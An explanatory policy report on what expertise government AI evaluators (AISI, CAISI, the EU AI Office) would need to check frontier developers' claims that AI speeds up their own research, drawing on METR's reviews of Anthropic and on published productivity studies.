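# Staffing Government Evaluators to Judge Claims That AI Speeds Up AI Research

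## Speedup claims and the government bodies that could check them

AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. The models write code, launch and watch training runs, repair broken experiments and answer technical questions that used to go to a colleague. During 2026 some of these companies began publishing figures on the extent of this use. A speedup claim is a developer's statement that AI makes its research faster, by a stated factor or for a stated share of the work. The claims come from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

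Several governments employ evaluators, people who examine a developer's models, data or claims without working for that developer. The main bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the testing centre in the US Commerce Department (called CAISI until autumn 2026 and CAISSI since) and the EU AI Office. Whether they can judge a speedup claim depends on what data they can get and whether their staff know frontier research well enough to interpret it.

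### What Anthropic and OpenAI claim

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, as Raj reported in *AI is now building AI*. The figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post in which the company proposed to track how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents, and where its computing power goes. The term "led" comes from a scale that Anthropic borrowed from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where no AI takes part, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large chunks of the work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can finish most of a task from a high-level prompt while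 a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 task types, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each type and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model rated the level of AI involvement. Anthropic's own caveats, reported in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, include the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of any standard method.

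The 26% figure would not measure speed even if it were graded perfectly. Suppose the tasks that Claude leads used to fill 26% of researchers' time and now take none. The other 74% takes as long as before, so the whole job goes 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude's help with the other tasks would raise that number, and the time people spend checking its output would lower it. Checking slows work at Anthropic, where human code review had become the bottleneck by June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

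Anthropic has been more tentative about speed itself. In August, it told the public that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares that sentence with the private version of the same risk report, which gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly exceed two. The estimate was so close to two that a modest change of method could move it above that threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a 5 November statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised the company's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

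OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, makes a different sort of claim, that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified pieces of research under human direction, including some that would occupy a skilled researcher for a few days. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. However, the longest tasks that OpenAI singles out when reporting success rates would take a person only four to eight hours, and a human had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful ones. The system may well meet OpenAI's definition, but the published numbers don't establish that it does.

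OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in a follow-up also titled *Research acceleration*. Between March and October, the estimated rate at which agents succeed on their own rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI also warned, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) noted, that part of the gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over. If staff learn to delegate the tasks agents are good at, the success rate rises even if the model stays the same.

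Usage figures are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In September OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, with an agent-workday defined as eight hours of running time. The November figure was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day. Because the denominators differ, the ratio of the two figures isn't useful. Neither figure measures speedup, since both include time that agents spend on work that leads nowhere.

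One output measure in the November update suggests less than a doubling. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's frontier models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, a composite of many benchmarks. Epoch's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is about a sixth higher, but the two figures cover different dates and use different versions of the index, and comparing them cannot separate the effect of AI assistance from that of more chips or staff.

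Outsiders already draw opposite conclusions from these numbers. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI does far worse on messy real research than benchmarks imply. By his reading, the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than prominent forecasts had projected. He mostly left out Anthropic because it had not released comparably detailed data.

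### Why a government would want to know

Developers have tied promises to these numbers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, which is why the "factor of 2" matters. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research, or when it brings a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that one took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI requires stronger security at High, and committed to halting further development at Critical until it had specified adequate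 safeguards.

Some soft evidence on the High level already exists. Infobae described an internal poll in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. The poll question used nearly the same wording as the threshold. It recorded the preferences of 28 people rather than their output, but it is the sort of evidence a government evaluator would want to follow up.

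The developer sets the threshold, takes the measurement and announces the result, and it can also revise the threshold's wording. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observed in his post *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August report came with more detailed threshold definitions than before, but that the new text on automated research was harder to parse. He expects any frontier developer to move a threshold or find a way around it if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below the threshold. An outside check is most useful when the estimate is close to the threshold, as Anthropic's is. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had access to the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged that the July models had plausibly crossed the company's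 early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low.

Speedup claims also matter for planning. If progress has doubled its pace, a rule that takes two years to write will arrive after four years' worth of change at the old rate. Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*, from March 2026, argued that policymakers should start by demanding data on how far research automation has gone, partly because Anthropic had admitted that it was getting harder to rule out having crossed its own thresholds. The think tank IFP goes further and would tie policy to the measurement. Governments would specify which automated research activities pose severe risks, set thresholds, and give companies incentives to move computing power and talent elsewhere once they exceed one. Such a scheme needs someone other than the company to measure the automation.

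### The three institutes

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and gave it its present name in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, researches the risks of advanced AI, and tests models for dangerous capabilities, usually before release. It has no founding statute and no power to compel a company to hand over anything, so it relies on voluntary arrangements with developers.

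On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI a chance to test it first, the first time it had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told the chair of a House of Commons committee that no organisation outside the United States had had access to the model. Later that month, Politico cited unnamed people as saying that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back their newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, until American authorities had tested them. Neither company had answered ITPro's request for confirmation by the time it published. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, so the cut-off wasn't total. But a body that can lose access to models within a month is badly placed to insist on seeing a company's internal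 research records, which are more sensitive.

The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed CAISI in June 2025. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a standards agency with no tradition of policing companies. Its job is to develop voluntary standards and to test commercial models, above all for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The executive branch created it without an act of Congress, and its first model access agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, were voluntary. Formally, it depends on companies' consent much as AISI does. But the White House backs its requests, and the September reports suggest that this backing makes companies much more likely to agree. A senior US official told Politico that early American review "has been our policy with every new frontier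 model".

Only the EU AI Office can legally require AI developers to answer its questions. It is part of the European Commission and enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including those of American companies that sell in Europe. The Commission can demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can also evaluate a model itself, if necessary with access to source code, and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these powers.

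It is less clear how far that extends to a company's research productivity. A request for information has to serve an assessment of compliance, so the Office would need to connect research acceleration to the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Act's recitals give some support for this, because they list models "training other models" among the risks to consider. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research and development before placing them on the market. A model that is never released may therefore not be covered, and such models matter a great deal to claims about research speedups. thezvi reported that Anthropic's August report covered an internal-only model, called Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

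### Testing a model and auditing a company

AISI and CAISI routinely test models by giving them tasks and scoring the results. They may ask a model to break into a simulated network, or to rerun the code behind a published paper and get the same numbers. This requires good tasks, skilled people and access to the model, but not access to the developer's offices.

To check a claim that AI has sped up a company's research, an evaluator has to compare the company's progress with the progress it would have made had its researchers worked without AI. No one can observe that alternative, so the evaluator has to infer it from records of how much computing power went into training, how many people worked on what, how fast internal models improved, and what staff say about their own work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development,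 and that measuring this requires direct evidence from inside the companies.

OpenAI's data are easy to misread when seen only in part. Experiments per active experimenter hit a record in August 2026 as use of the company's coding agents grew, but OpenAI pointed out that its computing power had also grown substantially since 2025. Either could explain the record. That same month, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the processing power allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. Researchers moved most of that capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop, so someone who followed only Astra would have greatly overestimated the overall decline.

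One outside audit of this second kind is public, and a nonprofit, METR, carried it out. METR spent 11 weeks on Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's small team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data, employee surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic invited METR in and kept the right to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The access that AISI lost in September was of the other kind, for testing models before release. In ITPro's account, everyone from the White House to the institute's director was arguing about who gets to do that testing, and staffing data and compute records did not come up.

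## What an evaluator has to know to check a speedup claim

The evidence in METR's audit of Anthropic ranged from compute records to interviews, and no single profession trains people to read all of it. An evaluator has to work out what the company's number measures, check the records behind it, judge whether the output has research value, estimate how much faster tasks speed up whole projects, separate AI's effect from the effect of extra chips and staff, and look for evidence the company left out. A capable generalist, such as a civil servant who is good with statistics but has never trained a model, can go wrong at each step.

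### What the number counts

"Twice as fast" might mean that a programmer finishes a task in half the time, that a researcher produces twice as much value in a day, or that the company's models improve at double the old pace. One company can truthfully report very different figures for these three measures. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but in its April system card it put the acceleration of its overall progress "well short of" a doubling. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in his own name, argues that the two statements are compatible because code is only part of a researcher's job and researchers are only one of the inputs to research. On his simplest assumptions, eight times the code makes a researcher 2.83 times as productive and the company's research 1.77 times as fast. Others at METR disagree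 with his modelling, but the three measures remain distinct whatever numbers are used in the model.

The baseline for a speedup claim matters as much as the unit. A speedup measured against researchers with no AI should be larger than one measured against researchers with 2024 tools, the baseline in OpenAI's threshold. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), nine economists, two of them at METR, point out that surveys measure AI's total contribution to productivity, but forecasting whether progress will accelerate requires knowing how much research effort one more increment of capability adds. That increment could add little even at a company where AI's total contribution is large.

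People also change what they work on. Kwa describes colleagues using agents for coding they would never do by hand, such as building a viewer for all the dependencies between a project's tasks, or redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. If such a job would take 20 hours by hand and takes one hour with an agent, the company hasn't saved 19 hours, because nobody would have done the job by hand.

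This step mostly requires knowledge of labour economics, plus enough machine learning to know which tasks are new. A generalist would probably make the mistake of accepting the company's unit, adding up the hours saved, and comparing the total with another company's figure in a different unit.

### The records behind the number

Staff surveys are the easiest evidence to collect. METR's *Featured Research* describes one in which 349 technical workers reported a median gain of 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. Evaluators have good reason to be wary of such answers.

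*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised METR trial with 16 developers and 246 real tasks. The developers had an average of five years' experience with their projects. They listed the tasks in advance, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Beforehand they forecast that AI would cut completion time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Outside experts had also predicted a reduction, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning specialists.

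The developers logged their own completion time for each task. Those logs showed a slowdown, but the developers afterward remembered a speedup, and it took random assignment to reveal the discrepancy.

The tools have since improved, and METR (2026) ran a follow-up from August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 newcomers took an estimated 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR concluded that these data were an unreliable guide to the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. Other developers refused to take part, partly because they didn't want to work without AI and partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some participants ran several agents at once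 and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one. A generalist who saw only the 4% figure might report that AI barely helps, without asking, as an experimental statistician would, which people and tasks were missing from the data.

Because METR published the data, outsiders could reanalyze them. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, found a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially and 25% for the developer with the largest estimated gain. A company's average could hide a similar spread, and an evaluator would need more than the average to detect it.

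Checking company records also requires a data engineer who can trace a figure back through the systems that produced it. Anthropic's eightfold rise in code, for example, is an average over "active contributors", meaning everyone who authored code in the previous twelve months. The average probably falls when salespeople start coding, and it rises when occasional contributors stop. Kwa doubts that this matters much, but only the company's list of authors could settle the question.

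Wordiness could matter much more. Kwa went back to the 2025 trial and found that developers added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing the eightfold rise by his middle estimate, 1.83, reduces it to 4.4, and his more cautious model then gives a researcher 1.84 to 2.08 times the old output. A twofold threshold falls inside that range. Someone with access to the code could measure its wordiness directly, but an evaluator who treats lines of code as a measure of output would have no reason to check.

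Session transcripts contain more information than line counts, but they aren't obviously easier to trust. METR (2026) tried using transcripts of 5,305 coding sessions from seven of its own technical staff, with a language model estimating how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The resulting time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to about 13 times. These figures depend on the model's guess about the time needed without AI, since nobody did the work by hand.

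### Whether the output has research value

Even if the records are sound and the agents did produce hundreds of experiments, someone still has to judge whether those experiments moved the research forward. That takes a machine learning researcher, preferably one who has worked on the same question.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested its title question using two unpublished papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each paper's central question went to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model use, further money for GPUs and open access to the web. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

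The agents did impressive engineering. They repaired crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code that reproduced every result. A generalist who counted experiments would have judged the week very productive, but the graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. Both agents had abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small datasets that were synthetic or hand-picked, and stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

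The test produced only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the question in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool reproduced nearly all of the failures, which strengthens the result, but the group still plans to repeat the test with newer models. The most important limitation for speedup claims is that nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier development depends on open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving a fixed metric, which agents already do well, then two rejected papers are weak evidence about a company's pace.

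Two AISI researchers, David Africa and Konstantinos Voudouris, helped set up one of the experiments and review the output. So the institute employs people who can do this step, at least for questions they have spent months on. Grading each paper took days.

Experts also disagree. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that when NeurIPS sent the same papers to two independent committees in 2021, the committees reached opposite verdicts on 23% of 882 papers. Committees accepting papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have split on 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. Rejections were more consistent, partly because most papers are rejected, and a rejected paper had only a 15% chance of acceptance on a second review. Of the papers that one committee singled out for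 special presentation, the other would have left out 89%.

In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the first such experiment in 2014, traced the inconsistency to reviewers' subjective judgments. Authors are no better at judging papers. In 2021 they gave their own submissions a median 70% chance of acceptance, when the real rate was about 26%. An institute with a single machine learning researcher therefore has only one opinion. It can probably rely on that opinion to recognise poor work like the two agent papers, but much less to judge whether a decent result is important.

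### From faster tasks to faster projects

The next calculation is short enough to do by hand. The numbers here are illustrative. AI makes coding five times faster and changes nothing else. If coding used to fill a share *s* of research time, a project that took one unit of time now takes (1 − *s*) + *s*/5, and the speedup is

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/5).

| Coding's share of research time before AI | Researchers' speedup | Research speedup if compute stays fixed |
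|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.47 | 1.24 |
| 60% | 1.92 | 1.43 |
| 70% | 2.27 | 1.57 |

If we leave the last column aside, a fivefold gain in coding speed doubles researchers' speed when coding's share of their work is 62.5%. An evaluator who estimates that share at 60% would therefore put the company below a twofold threshold, while one who estimates 70% would put it above. They would disagree even if the company's data on coding speed were perfect. The crude mistake is to report the fivefold gain in coding as a fivefold gain in research. A more defensible mistake is to take the share from job titles or timesheets without knowing whether "coding" included time spent working out why a training run had stalled. Kwa uses 50% throughout, which he says is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

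The formula also assumes that research needs code and everything else in fixed proportions, but researchers can often substitute one for the other. A researcher who can produce code quickly can try ten variants instead of reasoning out which one will work. The standard formula for partial substitution, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, turns a fivefold coding gain into a speedup of 5 to the power *s*, where *s* is coding's share of research time. If that share is half, fixed proportions give a speedup of 1.67 and Cobb-Douglas gives 2.24. Choosing between the formulas takes a labour economist, who will have to ask a machine learning researcher how the work is done.

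Kwa found a partial way round this. Strictly fixed proportions can't explain Anthropic's figures. If coding was half the job and nothing else got faster, even instantaneous coding could only have doubled the amount of code, but it rose eightfold. When he starts from how much code people produce instead of how fast they produce it, he estimates that researchers are between 2.75 and 2.91 times as productive across a wide range of assumptions about substitution. The estimate still depends on a guess about coding's share of the job. With his other assumptions unchanged, researchers are 2.3 times as productive if the share is 40% and 3.5 times if it is 60%.

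Limited compute lowers all of these numbers, because researchers who finish their code sooner still have to wait for chips to run the experiment. Kwa borrows a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, in which research speed equals the labour speedup raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by the growth in compute raised to the power 0.45. With compute fixed, that rule produces the table's last column, where no row reaches two. For research as a whole to go twice as fast, researchers would have to work about 3.5 times as fast, which in the illustrative company would require coding to fill about 90% of their time.

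The same rule applied to Kwa's estimates for Anthropic gives an overall speedup of 1.58 if coding was 40% of the job and 1.99 if it was 60%, compared with Anthropic's warning threshold of 2.

### Chips, staff and ideas

A company's research may well have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI assistance. In another invented case, a company doubles its research staff and triples its compute in a year, with no help from AI. On the same rough rule, its research goes 2.4 times as fast, so an evaluator who credited AI with the whole change since last year would be badly wrong. Those inputs are plausible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that total staff at frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year.

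The exponents in the rule are in dispute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how readily companies substitute researchers for computing power. A value above one means more of either can make up for a shortage of the other, and a value near zero means neither is much use alone. Their simplest model gave 2.58. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the scale of the largest models, the estimate fell to about zero. Faster researchers would keep getting results on the same chips under the first estimate, but would gain nothing without more experiments under the second. Which model fits depends on whether ideas need testing near full scale, and evaluators can't determine that from statistics alone.

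The inputs are also uncertain. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%, which would make research compute nine times training compute rather than a third of it. The two sources may well define their categories differently, which a data engineer with access to the company's job logs could check.

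AI agents make the accounts even less clear because they run on chips. OpenAI announced in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. That share could still be small, since a hundredfold rise from 0.01% would bring it only to 1%. The nine economists found no public data on what developers spend on this kind of compute. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest tracking the share of research spending that goes to compute as one sign of automation. This number is useful, but a generalist could easily misread it because it also rises when a company buys more chips for experiments.

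Even the normal pace of progress is uncertain. Researchers often express it as the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given capability. Two estimates of that fall, both covering the whole process of building a model, are 3.5-fold and tenfold. Compared as exponential growth rates, the second is about 1.8 times the first, so the uncertainty about the baseline is almost as large as the doubling the evaluator is trying to detect.

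Ideas also come unevenly. AI may speed up work on one component, such as the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip, and progress jumps until that component approaches its limit. If those programs already run at 50% efficiency, their efficiency can at most double. A machine learning researcher would know which gains have such a limit, while a generalist might assume the trend will continue.

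An experiment that gave teams random amounts of staff and compute would answer many of these questions, but it would be expensive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a cheap alternative: asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Managers may misjudge this as badly as developers misjudged their own speed, but an evaluator could ask the question in an afternoon and compare the answers across teams.

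### What the company left out

A company can leave out relevant information without meaning to mislead. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues noticed that the 81-page system card didn't mention this. The marketing claim and the system card were for different readers, and people who read only the first would have got a different picture of how automated the company's research was from people who read only the second.

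Selective reporting can also make a system look better than it is. AI can generate papers cheaply, so a developer could submit dozens to conferences, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. The acceptances would then be weak evidence that the system reliably does good research. Chan and colleagues similarly warn that companies might omit weak benchmark results or report them selectively.

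A generalist is likely to check whatever records the company provides. A researcher who has worked at a developer knows what other records to ask for, such as logs of abandoned training runs and records of how compute was allocated. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers a starting list that pairs each quantity outsiders can't yet estimate with the data developers could release. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) identifies the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress as the weakest. An evaluator should probably examine that link most closely, because a missing record there could change the overall conclusion. The statistician also has a role here, since missing data caused the 2025 follow-up trial to go wrong.

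### Would checking procedures be enough?

A government might send ordinary auditors instead of recruiting frontier researchers, just as accountants audit airlines without being able to fly. The auditors would confirm that the company defined its measure in advance, sampled its tasks fairly, kept its records and calculated its results correctly.

There are good arguments for this. Many of the errors above are procedural, such as a changing denominator or a batch of tasks that staff held back. And if expert committees disagree with each other on nearly a quarter of papers, two evaluators may be sure to agree only on the procedural part of an audit.

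The two agent papers are the best test of the idea. The code ran, the results reproduced, and Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the logs. The agents had even dropped attractive claims when the data failed to support them. An audit of procedures would have passed this work, and the people who knew the subject thought it clearly bad. (Strictly, a formal check would have caught both papers for running past the nine-page limit. Cutting a page would have fixed that and left the science exactly as poor.)

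Software can't yet replace a knowledgeable evaluator. An AI reviewer that the agents consulted never accepted a draft, while another reviewing tool recommended accepting early versions. Both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the first reviewer can distinguish good papers from bad ones or would reject anything.

A procedural audit can't determine the coding share either. An auditor can confirm that a company used 70% and applied it consistently, but checking whether the right figure is 60% requires knowing how researchers spent their time. In the illustrative company, that difference determines the outcome. A procedural audit can establish that a company calculated its figure as it described, which is well worth knowing about a number that triggers safety commitments, but it can't establish whether research is going twice as fast.

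### How quickly the knowledge goes out of date

People learn what researchers do all day mostly by working as researchers, and the job is changing fast. There seems to be no direct measurement of how quickly a former researcher's knowledge goes out of date, so the next best evidence is how quickly the work has changed. Code per contributor at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. A researcher who left in the autumn of 2025 missed most of that rise. METR's trial design worked in early 2025 but broke down within a year because too many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

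Experts' expectations become outdated as their experience does. Before running the agents, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors, but the agents did not. In the developer trial a year earlier, the experts had been too optimistic. Knowing the older research may even be a handicap. When METR (2026) asked technical workers how much AI had raised the value of their work, its own staff gave lower answers than any other group. METR suspects that its staff had in mind its past findings on the gap between perceived and real gains. They may have been sensibly cautious, or a 2025 result may have skewed their judgement about 2026.

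Some knowledge lasts much longer. The graders objected to hand-picked data and to a sweeping conclusion drawn from a few failed tests, both of which would have been faults ten years ago. The time calculation also uses the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Somebody who left an AI developer in 2024 may remember that share better than current staff do, but would be a poor guide to the present one. In Kwa's models, coding could now take anywhere from 17% to 83% of research time, depending on how easily code replaces other work.

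Knowledge of daily practice at a frontier developer probably stays current for about six to nine months. Regular interviews with current staff and heavy use of the same tools could keep it current for longer, though probably not indefinitely. Judgement about experiments should stay useful for years.

### The smallest team that covers every step

Four people could check a speedup claim. Two should be machine learning researchers, because a single reviewer's verdict is so unreliable, and at least one of them should have left a frontier developer within the past year. They would judge the output, estimate the coding share and know which records to ask for. The third would be an economist experienced in randomised trials, who would choose the units and formula and separate AI's effect from that of staff and compute. The fourth would be a data engineer, who would trace the company's figures back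 through its code repositories and job logs. If an institute can't find one person who knows both economics and randomised trials, it needs a fifth.

Even then, two researchers can't grade work in every branch of the field. Kirgis and colleagues needed authors from each original paper, so the core team would have to bring in outside specialists for a few days at a time, under terms that let them see confidential material. The economist and the data engineer could come from a statistical agency or a university, but the recent researcher has to come from one of a few companies.

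## What outside reviewers have found, and on what terms

METR has come closer than anyone else to doing such a check. In 2026 it twice reviewed what Anthropic had written about automated research in its risk reports, the company's periodic assessments of how dangerous its models are. For the February report, METR had a set of documents and about seven weeks. For the August report, it had 11 weeks and a large amount of internal data, and it found a problem that nobody could have found from the published text alone.

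### The survey of 16 staff

In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. The argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The lowest answer they could choose was "under 50%". Five of them at first gave a different answer, and one never answered the question directly.

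METR published its verdict in May. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic hadn't shown this, and it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. METR accepted the conclusion because its own tests had found the model incapable of research in key fields, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields in the months since its release.

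Someone trained in survey methods could have found most of the flaws. "Under 50%" covers both a person who thinks automation is nearly impossible and a person who puts it at 49%, and a claim of very low risk depends on telling them apart. The sample was also so small that even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had said no, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with 17% of the whole staff saying yes. The five initial answers are 31% of the sample. People do misread survey questions, so it can be reasonable to go back and ask what they meant, but a company that asks only the people with inconvenient answers will find only the mistakes in one direction.

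METR also objected to the survey's framing and pointed to its earlier research on how badly calibrated such answers are. Its developer trial is one example of that research. METR could easily raise this objection because it had run the studies. A survey expert from another field might have accepted that researchers know how much a tool helps them.

Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. A reviewer with access to the individual responses could catch this by counting them, without knowing any machine learning. The error barely changes the result, since 15 unanimous answers are consistent with up to 18% dissent and 16 with up to 17%, but it is a reason to recount everything else.

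The most serious flaw was in Anthropic's argument, not its survey. The argument concentrated on full automation, and METR replied that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it, which could contribute to the same danger. A model that cannot replace a researcher might still double the output of the researchers who use it. Seeing this flaw took knowledge of AI research, since a statistician could have fixed every question in the survey without noticing that it measured the wrong thing.

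The claim also covered research in any field, while METR's work concentrates on general autonomous capabilities and on AI research. Biologists would be better placed to judge whether a model could automate a branch of biology. Anthropic later asked SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to review the chemical and biological weapons chapter of its August report.

METR did the May review with a small team under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. METR published two versions. The updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accounts for changes Anthropic was expected to make, but METR still didn't think the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR advises readers to use the original version, which reviews the report as Anthropic first supplied it. This is sensible, because a review of only the corrected text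 would have left out much of what the reviewers caught.

### Eleven weeks with the internal data

In May METR recommended a bigger survey with finer-grained answers and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning of a change. By August it was looking at much of that evidence itself. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Sam McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had started the process earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating.

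The new project ran from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's staffing at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work in total. The job seems to need four people, but METR had help from two Anthropic researchers who, in METR's opinion, knew more than anyone else at the company about measuring the acceleration. They met the team often, collected data, ran analyses and commented on the work. METR probably couldn't have finished in 11 weeks without them, but their help meant that Anthropic did part of the evaluation of itself.

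thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reproduces METR's summary of what it could see. Along with the performance, compute, staffing and survey data, METR had sample benchmark tasks with graded answers, records of how efficiently the company had turned computing power into better models over the years, notes on which staff had produced which advances, code counts, and the amount spent on running agents. METR agreed the scope of its interviews in advance, and they left out the most sensitive topics. Anthropic also refused a small number of requests for data.

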